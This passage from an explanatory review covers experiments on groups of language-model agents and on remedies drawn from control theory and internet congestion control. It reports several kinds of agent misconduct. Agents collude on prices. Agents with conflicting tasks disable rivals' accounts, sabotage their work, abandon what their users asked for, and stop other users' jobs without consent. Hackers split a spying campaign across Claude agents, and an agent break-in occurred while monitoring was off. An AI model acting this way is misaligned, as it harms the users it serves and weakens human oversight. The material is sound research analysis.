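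Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion. The board served the same purpose as the shared store in the Tampere experiment, except that a seller has to post prices to compete, so each price is both part of the seller's work and a message to rivals.

### Coordination or the same choice twice

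Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement. Sellers with identical costs and products would also charge the same price under perfect competition. That price would be close to cost, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the prices that the agents matched. Copies of one model may also make the same choice independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of work the same name.

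If every seller has a cost of 10 and adds 50%, they all charge 15, even if none can see the others' prices. The sellers have no effect on one another. In *tacit coordination*, by contrast, each seller's price depends on what the others have posted, although they have agreed on nothing. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing one seller's cost or what it observes.

| Change | Sellers that choose alike independently | Sellers that follow one another's prices |
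|---|---|---|
| Hide the other sellers' prices | Prices stay the same | Prices may drift apart |
| Raise one seller's cost from 10 to 12 | That seller moves to 18, and the others stay at 15 | The others may respond to its new price |
| Force one seller to cut its price | The others don't respond | The others respond |

In Fish and colleagues' market, the result with different kinds of agents and the agents' response to a rival's price changes both suggest that identical models don't explain everything. But two different models may still have learned similar habits from similar text, so hiding the prices would be a more direct test.

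Sellers that respond to rivals' prices are not necessarily colluding in the economists' sense. The two booksellers on Amazon followed each other's prices exactly, but neither was trying to keep the other's price high. To establish collusion, an experimenter would also have to show that prices are above the competitive level and calculate, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did, whether a seller could gain by departing from them. Competition policy, however, typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note. That would cover the minimum prices that Anthropic's agents negotiated in private, but perhaps not the prices they matched on the public board.

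## Experiments with language-model agents in shared workspaces

Agents in a shared workspace can overwrite one another's files, use up a common budget or stop one another's programs, whereas sellers in a simulated market can do little to one another except change a price. Several research groups published experiments on such agents between August and November 2026. The groups of agents often did worse than a single agent, or worse than the shared resources allowed, but not always for the same reason.

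### How behaviour changes without retraining

A language model's weights stay fixed while it works on a task, but its *context* changes. The context is the text the model receives before each action, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the results of its commands. When an agent opens a log, or a file that another agent has edited, the text enters its context and can change what it does next without changing its policy.

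In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe software they wrote to run teams of agents. Each agent has its own context and a queue of events, such as new tasks and messages. The software adds the next event to the agent's context and calls the model, which may then run commands, edit shared files or send messages to other agents' queues. The agents can't read one another's reasoning, so they affect one another only through messages and files.

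A queue can also delay messages until they are too late to use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested personal assistants that each acted for one user while arranging a shared food order or trip. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. News of the request went out to the agent that placed the final order in 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, but entered that agent's context in time in only 47% to 67%. When it did, the order met the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't.

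Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes that had failed. Without any change, 46% succeeded for Claude Opus 5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read all its messages, the success rates rose to 73% and 62%. Late information therefore probably contributed to many of the failures.

Information can also fail to spread even when agents have time to discuss it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

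### Three agents with conflicting tasks

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model each had to convert the same Python program, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

Each agent's work interfered with the others'. With every model, the agents quickly treated the interference as deliberate, although the others were only following their own instructions. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others', for example by disabling other agents' accounts, stopping their programs and disguising their own. Each countermeasure gave the other agents more evidence of hostility, so the conflict escalated.

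Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome: force, when one agent won by locking the others out; passivity, when all but one agent gave up; a truce that everyone agreed to; or no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. But in some truces between Mythos agents, one had first locked the others out and later reversed this, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

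The two units that heated and cooled the same room also escalated because their targets conflicted, but unlike language-model agents, they couldn't detect the conflict or change their targets. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had different instructions, left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

Some agents agreed to truces that ignored what their users wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest partly because it expected to win, and the other two agents then abandoned their tasks. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

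### Three causes of joint failure

At least three things could have contributed to this conflict:

- *Conflicting instructions.* The program could not end up in three languages at once.
- *Feedback.* Each agent responded to the others' actions, and its response changed what they did next.
- *Correlated behaviour.* Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they receive similar input, even if none of them responds to another. Here, all three may have made the same wrong guess about the others' motives.

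Anthropic found correlated behaviour in several other experiments. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When a group had to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

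When agents choose the same name, the result is usually a minor nuisance, but the problem is more serious when many agents make the same choice about a scarce resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

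Anthropic attributes this to conformity, but feedback may have contributed too. When other agents' requests crowd out an agent's own, it has a reason to send more, which crowds out the others further. The final count is the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the agents polled this fast from the beginning or sped up as their requests failed.

### Telling feedback from the same choice

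*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes experiments that can separate the two. Each agent had one job and, in every round, chose one of two servers or waited. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. If too many agents chose a server, a lottery decided whose jobs it accepted.

The first experiment tested the effect of feedback. In one condition, groups of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna received a report of how many requests each server had accepted and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose server A. The ten rejected agents then all switched to server B, which was idle, and the eight that B couldn't serve all went back to A. After three rounds, 14 jobs were complete, but all 16 would have been complete if the rejected agents had kept trying A.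 Without the report, most of the rejected agents kept trying A, and the groups finished sooner.

Hiding such a report can also do harm. In another test, server A failed and then recovered, but the official status page still listed it as unavailable. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines when they could learn from the report that a request to A had succeeded, and 74% when the report was hidden.

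To test for correlated behaviour, Ezaki and colleagues used a single final round in which no agent could see or respond to another's choice. Nine agents received identical prompts, which included correct evidence that A was working again. With most models, all nine agents sent their requests to A, which completed six jobs while B sat idle. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of about 0.74, an average of 7.4 jobs would have been completed, compared with eight if the requests had been divided perfectly.

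The researchers then added a random number to the prompts without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, so only the grouping differed.

| Jobs completed on average, out of 8 | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
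|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose server A about as often when they shared one number (160 of 216 decisions) as when their numbers differed (158), but with different numbers they no longer all chose the same server. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B with a number below 0.7 and usually chose it with a higher one, so a group that shares a high number tends to crowd into B, the smaller server. The numbers did not affect Claude Haiku 5.5's choices, so whether different numbers help depends on the model.

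The agents in the final round were still coupled, because each one's chance of success depended on how many others chose the same server, but there was no feedback loop because the round ended before any agent could respond. Telling the agents how many others were competing did not reliably help either. Haiku agents still always chose A, and Luna agents spread out more with one layout of the status report but less with another.

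### Many agents on one codebase

Anthropic's game-building experiment involved longer tasks and more ways for agents to interfere with one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent could propose changes to the common code as *pull requests*, which take effect only once someone merges them. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged and *code sharing*, roughly the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written.

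The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents that edit the same file at the same time can't take one another's changes into account, just as the programs on the water tank couldn't when they all corrected the same error at once.

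Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This weakens the coupling between the agents, and a network with fewer connections is more likely to be stable, but it also gives up much of the benefit of working together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. All the games were poor, and it made little difference whether the prompt asked agents to form their own teams, assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive.

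### Problems that no agent checks for

A group of agents can also lack feedback it needs. Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and each patient cost $4,000 to treat or $500 to discharge. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445 even if the program treated only patients with sepsis.

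The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using the same model for every agent in a comparison. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

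In a second task, a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore poorly predicted how a team of its copies would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. An agent working alone usually ran the finished program on real patient records, found that it missed cases and tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix problems they found outside their own part, so the program's errors often did not lead to changes in its code.

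The table shows how much higher the share of sepsis cases caught was for each arrangement than for the basic team, in percentage points, across all five models. The last column gives the difference after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the basic team | Improvement after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
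| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Adding the lead seems to have worked by restoring the testing and fixing, while the specification probably made agents more cautious in their own parts. Only the lead and the specification together worked reliably across models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

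The adjustment may overstate the role of responsibility. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, discovered and fixed problems, and it had access to each run's final result. Requiring a quotation for every positive judgement limits the resulting bias but may not remove it. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The effect of the safety lead is better evidence because the researchers changed that directly.

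### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams had a common task. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each work for a different user but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and compared one agent that served everyone with a team that had one agent per user. One environment was the joint food orders and trips. In another, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In a third, programmers' agents competed to merge fixes before a deadline. The fourth was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved someone else's.

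The table gives results for three of them, in which the agents in a team could message one another. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible. The third row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
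|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Many agents did nothing when they shared a computing budget, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol agents, it fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. This usually went with a higher total score.

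Messages were essential in some environments but not in all. In the computing-budget environment, the Opus 5 team completed 7% of the possible value without them. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team did better without messages, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 70% in the matching episodes with them. Those agents could still coordinate through traces, because they could read the shared patient notes and the calendar.

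A single agent has all the information in one context and can weigh the users' interests against one another, so comparing it with a team can't by itself show whether conflicting goals, missing information or something else caused the difference in results. The follow-up tests are more informative. In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list. After the researchers instructed them not to do this and to act on what other callers had said, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. The teams then did better than the single agent had without those instructions, so dividing the work did not make most of their original failures unavoidable.

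### A town where money stopped moving

Agents can also respond to one another too little. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated Nepali lakeside town with 100 language-model agents. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses, where they could set prices and wages. The software recorded every payment.

The researchers compared towns where tourists arrived at a rate of 0.5 or 6 per hour. The higher rate raised business revenue by a factor of 4.62, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each of those earned 3.07 times as much. Wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance. Business owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices in both cases.

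Giving money directly to agents did not make it circulate either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of it almost two simulated weeks later. The agents spent about 4% of the gift, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. If all spending became someone else's income and everyone spent 4% of any extra income, a gift of 5,000 rupees would lead to about 208 rupees of spending in total, compared with 5,000 rupees if everyone spent 50%.

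The agents could change prices but rarely did, calling the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 tool calls. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the starting menus also made prices sticky by design, and they did not test whether reminding owners would change the result. Other feedback also had little effect. Invitations to talk failed about 95% of the time, mostly because of a limit on conversations, and the agents kept sending them even though the error message gave the reason for the failure.

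Replacing the model changed every outcome measured, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' long-term memory had no detectable effect on economic outcomes, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed with only six pairs of runs. How strongly a shock spreads through a town of such agents may therefore depend heavily on which model runs them.

### From safe agents to safe groups

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, or have a dangerous ability that no member has alone. In one example, hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. In another, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

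Anderson calls some of these conclusions speculative. The agents that found the hidden message board in the July incident were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged their misbehaviour more than caused it. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for those tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The sepsis experiment is better evidence because it compared a team with a single agent using the same model and task. But the gap almost disappeared for some models, so the experiment suggests that teams often differ from single agents, but not always.

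### How close the experiments are to real use

Ezaki and colleagues could separate feedback from correlated behaviour because they controlled exactly what each agent observed. To get that control, they used a very simple environment with two servers and a few rounds. Even in this environment, results shifted over time. With the same prompt, GPT-6 Luna chose server A in 27% of decisions in one batch and 52% in another.

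Anthropic's conflict experiment uses more realistic tools but can't separate the causes of the conflict. Giving all three agents the same target language would show how much the conflicting instructions mattered, and using three different models would test whether identical models made the conflict worse. Anthropic reports neither comparison. It says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment, but the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the machines. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore warns against using figures such as the 98% to estimate how often conflicts occur or end well in practice.

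Anthropic tested only its own models, as did Srinivasan and colleagues. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike because they will have different backgrounds and often run on different models. Those differences should reduce correlated behaviour but would not remove feedback or conflicting instructions.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, tested agents under conditions closer to real work. The agents ran in a live laboratory with lasting memory, email, chat, files and the ability to run commands, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Some of the interactions were deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, so the study is more useful for finding possible failures than for estimating how common they are.

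## Finding and weakening the coupling

People who run agents on a real system usually have to start from logs of what each agent read and did, rather than from controlled experiments. These logs can be very misleading, because an agent that controls something well leaves little evidence of what it is responding to.

### Why logs mislead

Suppose two units heat or cool a room, and the temperature error is the sum of their outputs. Unit 1 follows a slow schedule. Its output rises by 1 degree per step from −10 to 10, falls back to −10 and starts again. Unit 2 is meant to keep the error at zero, so at each step it subtracts the latest error from its own output. The table shows the steps around the peak of the schedule.

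| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of unit 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Output of unit 2 | −6 | −7 | −8 | −9 | −10 | −9 | −8 |
| Temperature error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Unit 1 alone would move the temperature across a range of 20 degrees, but with unit 2 running, the temperature stays within 1 degree of its target. Over a whole cycle, the temperature has a correlation of only 0.09 with each unit's output, while the two outputs have a correlation of −0.985 with each other. Unit 2 reads only the temperature, but someone who inferred causes from these correlations would conclude that the units respond directly to each other and hardly affect the temperature.

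Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a similar controller in continuous time with a random disturbance that the controller could not observe. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the quantity it was controlling. The correlation between the disturbance and that quantity was 0.043. Neither of the two small correlations could be distinguished from zero in these runs. Collecting more data would not help, because a controller removes the correlation between the disturbance and the quantity it controls.

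A log with exact times helps a little. In the table, unit 2's output is always minus unit 1's previous output, so the log would at least show which unit moves first. Logs can also show a correlation without any coupling, as when copies of one model make the same choice independently. Intervening gets around both problems. Kennaway points out that the lack of an effect is sometimes informative, because if someone tries to change the temperature and it hardly moves, something is probably counteracting the change.

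### Four tests

The most direct test is to perturb one agent and watch the others. If unit 1's output jumps by an extra 3 degrees and stays there, the temperature rises by 3 degrees for a single step, until unit 2 lowers its output by 3 degrees and keeps it there. An experimenter who checked only the temperature a few steps later would see no change, so the experiment should also record the other agents' actions. Language-model agents also vary from run to run, which can hide a small effect. If an agent's output has a standard deviation of 10 and the perturbation shifts it by 1, the shift reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the perturbation and 800 without.

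A perturbation shows that one agent affects another, but not whether a problem depends on the second agent's response affecting the first. Freezing the other agents can test this. Three programs with k = 0.8 make the water level swing more and more widely, but if an engineer locks two of the valves shut, the third program brings the level to its target, so the swings must depend on the other two programs. If the agents learn, one can freeze only their policies and let them keep acting, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS. This separates the slow loop, which runs through learning, from the fast one, which runs through the agents' actions.

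Another option is to give each agent a private copy of the environment, as the Tampere researchers did with the key-value store. If the joint behaviour disappears, it must have depended on sharing. If the agents still behave alike, they are making the same choice independently. A private copy also removes the load that other agents put on a resource, whereas freezing an agent can leave a constant load in place, so investigators can use both tests to distinguish crowding from feedback. The copy has to include everything the agents share, because a forgotten cache or a common request limit would keep them coupled.

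Finally, an engineer can increase the number of agents. In the tank example, the factor that multiplies the error at each step falls from 0.2 with one program to −0.6 with two. The engineer could predict from these two cases that a third program would make the level unstable. Real systems are rarely this regular. Adding agents often adds work too, so a fair comparison keeps the work and resources per agent constant, or runs the same number of agents on private copies of the environment.

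Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommend several tests of this kind in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Their suggestions include making small changes to the set-up, adding agents to look for tipping points, introducing a deliberately faulty agent, and comparing the system with a single agent. They warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply.

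### Taking turns, responding less and waiting

The three programs make the tank unstable when they act at the same moment, but they work well if they take turns and each reads the gauge after the previous program's water has arrived. A tank that starts 10 centimetres low is 2 centimetres low after the first program acts, 0.4 after the second and 0.08 after the third. Each full round multiplies the error by 0.2³ = 0.008.

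Taking turns requires the programs to wait for one another and use fresh readings. If each reading is two turns old, the water level has the same growing swings as with one program and a two-step delay, because the effect on the tank is the same whichever program moves the water. Taking turns also doesn't resolve conflicting targets. Two heating units set to 22 and 18 degrees would still drive their outputs apart if they alternated.

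Agents can also keep acting at the same time but each make smaller corrections. Three programs that each use a third of the original gain, about 0.27, together behave like one program with k = 0.8. This requires knowing how many programs are running. If two of them shut down, the remaining program needs 15 steps instead of 3 to reduce a 10-centimetre error to less than a millimetre, and a leak of 4 centimetres per step leaves the level 15 centimetres low instead of 5.

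When agents can't agree on an order, they can act at random times. If each of the three programs keeps k = 0.8 but acts with a probability of one third at each step, all three act together once in 27 steps on average. The error grows in those steps, but the average squared error still falls by 53% per step.

With *random back-off*, an agent whose request fails waits for a random time before trying again, and doubles the range of possible waits after each further failure. Two agents that each choose between two time slots collide again half the time, but with eight slots they collide one time in eight. The waiting time thus adjusts to the competition without agents needing to know how many others there are, though they can wait longer than necessary once a resource is free. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue apparently had no such rule. Copies of one model should get their random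 numbers from software instead of choosing the waits themselves, since they might all choose the same one.

Markets sometimes make everyone wait, as with the five-second trading pause in 2010. This gives people and slower programs time to respond but also blocks useful trades. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend automatic pauses for marketplaces where agents trade, for example when many agents switch supplier at once. They also recommend a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market.

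A compulsory delay could backfire, because acting on old readings made a cautious program unstable on the tank. The delay is safer if the agent has to take a fresh reading at the end of it and can still cancel.

### Locks, versions and files that merge

Agents that edit the same file can overwrite one another's work. A *lock* gives one agent the sole right to edit until it has finished. The others have to wait, and an agent that crashes may never release its lock. Two agents can also block each other if each holds a lock that the other needs. A time limit on locks solves both problems but may interrupt an agent that is merely slow.

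With *version checks*, agents don't wait to start. If two agents read version 7 of a file, the first to finish saves version 8. The software then rejects the second agent's changes because they were based on version 7, and that agent has to read the new version and try again. This works well when conflicts are rare, but when they are common, agents repeatedly lose work that may have taken many minutes.

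*Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) avoid both the waiting and the refusals. Each agent edits its own copy, and the software combines the edits by rules that give every copy the same final content, whatever order the edits arrive in. A shared counter, for example, can store a separate tally for each agent and display the sum. With text, the software keeps what both agents inserted, even if the result makes no sense.

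*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small web programs. For each program, agents worked one after another in 50 runs and in parallel in another 50. One agent wrote an outline with gaps, and up to five others filled them in. To claim a gap, an agent entered its name, waited 50 milliseconds and went ahead only if its name was still there. This wait seems too short to prevent two agents from claiming the same gap, because half the updates took at least 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents and one in twenty took 200 or more.

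| Program | Time, one after another | Time, in parallel | Change in time | Change in length of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Text editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

Overall, the parallel runs took 13% longer. Pugachev emphasises that they took less time per character in five of the six tasks, and attributes the slowdowns to the extra code. But total time matters more to users, who are waiting for a working program. A language model rated the parallel runs' finished code 25% higher for performance and 8% lower for code quality, but no human checked the ratings.

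Pugachev classed the three tasks that got faster as loosely coupled, meaning that few parts relied on something another part had set up, and the three that got slower as tightly coupled. This is the expected pattern, but Pugachev judged the coupling by hand from the finished code, and elsewhere describes the text editor as highly coupled.

The copies always ended up identical, and no merge failed. But in a sample of 60 runs, Pugachev found conflicts in meaning, such as two agents declaring the same variable. He puts the rate at about 5% to 10%, but also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the true rate is unclear. The experiment compared parallel with sequential work on the same kind of file, so it can't show whether locks or version checks would have done better.

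### How the internet recovered from congestion

The internet provides the best example of a remedy that works among huge numbers of independent programs. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) traced much of the drop to the software that sent the data.

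Computers send data in small units called packets. When packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the network drops new arrivals. A sender that doesn't receive an acknowledgement in time sends the packet again. During congestion, acknowledgements came late, so senders resent packets that were still in the queue. The extra packets made the queue longer and delayed acknowledgements further.

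Jacobson and Karels described the load on the network as

L(t+1) = N + γL(t)

Here N is new traffic, and γ is the share of the previous load that remains or comes back as repeated packets. With γ = 0.5, the load settles at twice the new traffic, and with γ = 0.9, at ten times. When γ is above 1, the load grows exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast as the queue grows.

Their remedy limits each sender's *window*, the number of packets it can have in transit. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and roughly doubles it each round trip. Once the connection nears the network's capacity, it adds only one packet per round trip and halves the window when a packet is lost. Better timers keep senders from resending packets that are only late, and a sender waits exponentially longer between retries if the same packet keeps failing. Routers needed no changes because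 they already dropped packets when full.

Jacobson and Karels tested this with four pairs of computers sharing one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole capacity. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the solution is still in use. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later versions that also treat growing delay as a sign of congestion, so senders can slow down before packets are lost.

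### Why unequal senders converge

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained why adding a constant to the sending rate and then cutting it by a fraction works. In their model, senders don't know the link's capacity or how many other senders there are. They receive only a signal of whether the link is overloaded.

Suppose sender A starts at a rate of 8 and sender B at 2, on a link that can carry 11. Each adds 1 per round, and both halve their rates when the total exceeds 11. After one round their rates are 9 and 3, which total 12, so they drop to 4.5 and 1.5. Adding the same amount to both rates keeps the gap between them at 6, and halving both cuts it to 3.

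| Number of cuts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rate after the cut | 8 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.38 | 3.19 |
| B's rate after the cut | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Gap | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Other rules don't shrink the gap between the senders' rates. If both senders raised and lowered their rates by constant amounts, the gap would stay at 6. If they used constant factors instead, A would always send four times as much as B. But even with the better rule, the total keeps moving between 6 and 12, so some capacity goes unused.

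The argument assumes that every sender gets the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call this assumption unrealistic in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. If B were sending at 3 and the other sender at 9, and only B lost a packet, B would halve its rate to 1.5 and the gap would grow from 6 to 7.5. In the test with four pairs of computers, two connections still got 8 kilobytes per second and the other two 4.5, because some receivers sent acknowledgements less often.

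Delay sets another limit. A sender can't detect congestion until a signal returns, and by then it may have sent many more packets. Kennaway's controller shows how this delay limits any such loop. It is stable only if its gain is below about 1 divided by the delay, so doubling the delay halves the strongest safe response. Senders with shorter round trips also add packets more often, so they tend to get a larger share.

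The method also works only if senders comply. If A refused to slow down and stayed at 9, B would soon be left with a rate between about 1 and 2. Jacobson and Karels acknowledged that senders alone can't guarantee fair shares, and planned for routers to drop most of the packets from any sender that took too much. Reid and colleagues argued in 2026 that agents face the same problem, because an organisation that tells its agents to hold back will lose out to others that don't. They therefore want whoever runs the shared resource to enforce limits, for example through quotas or prices.

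### What separation costs

Giving agents separate files, budgets or areas of work removes coupling more thoroughly than any timing rule, but the agents can then learn less from one another. An Anthropic experiment on finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects gives some idea of how much they lose. In one arrangement, agents worked separately, each searching an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, while another agent decided which findings were new and valid.

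With Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The group found 266 using 27 million, or about three times as many per token. But the separate agents were confined to the core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two arrangements comparable per token.

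The group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere. Testing a group with the same freedom but no forum would show how much coordination contributed. The agents in the group did build their own tools and specialise in certain kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group missed 9 that the separate agents found, so using both methods found more flaws than either alone.

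Separating agents does little harm in this kind of search because one agent's mistake doesn't damage another's work. It does more harm when the parts have to fit together, because agents that keep to their own part may leave nobody to check the whole. That is why naming a safety lead helped the teams that wrote the sepsis program.

### What the Gradient Institute recommends

The 2025 guidance by Reid and colleagues is for organisations that control all of their agents. It recommends testing first in simulations, then in isolation with realistic tools, then in a small pilot, before full use with monitoring. Because simulations leave things out, it suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the organisation would plan for a 10% failure rate. The factor depends on how much the organisation trusts the simulation, so choosing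 it is largely a matter of judgement.

The 2026 guidance also covers agents from different organisations. It recommends fixed formats for what agents pass to one another, records of who created each shared file and on what evidence, and tests with deliberately delayed or corrupted messages to see whether the group limits a fault or amplifies it. It also calls for monitoring the whole group, because many individually reasonable actions can together cause harm, with no decisive step in the logs.

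Both guides mainly bring together other people's research, and the evidence for individual measures is uneven. One recommended measure is using different models so that agents don't all make the same mistake. But Reid and colleagues themselves describe a case where this was not enough, from the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of where the file came from might have helped, but nobody reran the episode with one.

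Reid and colleagues also acknowledge a wide gap between what current tests cover and what happens in real use. The gap is widest when agents belong to different organisations, because no company can freeze or copy another company's agents. They propose shared test environments where companies would have to test their agents together. Where none exists, a company can build stand-ins for the agents its own might meet, but the results then depend on how closely the stand-ins resemble the real agents.
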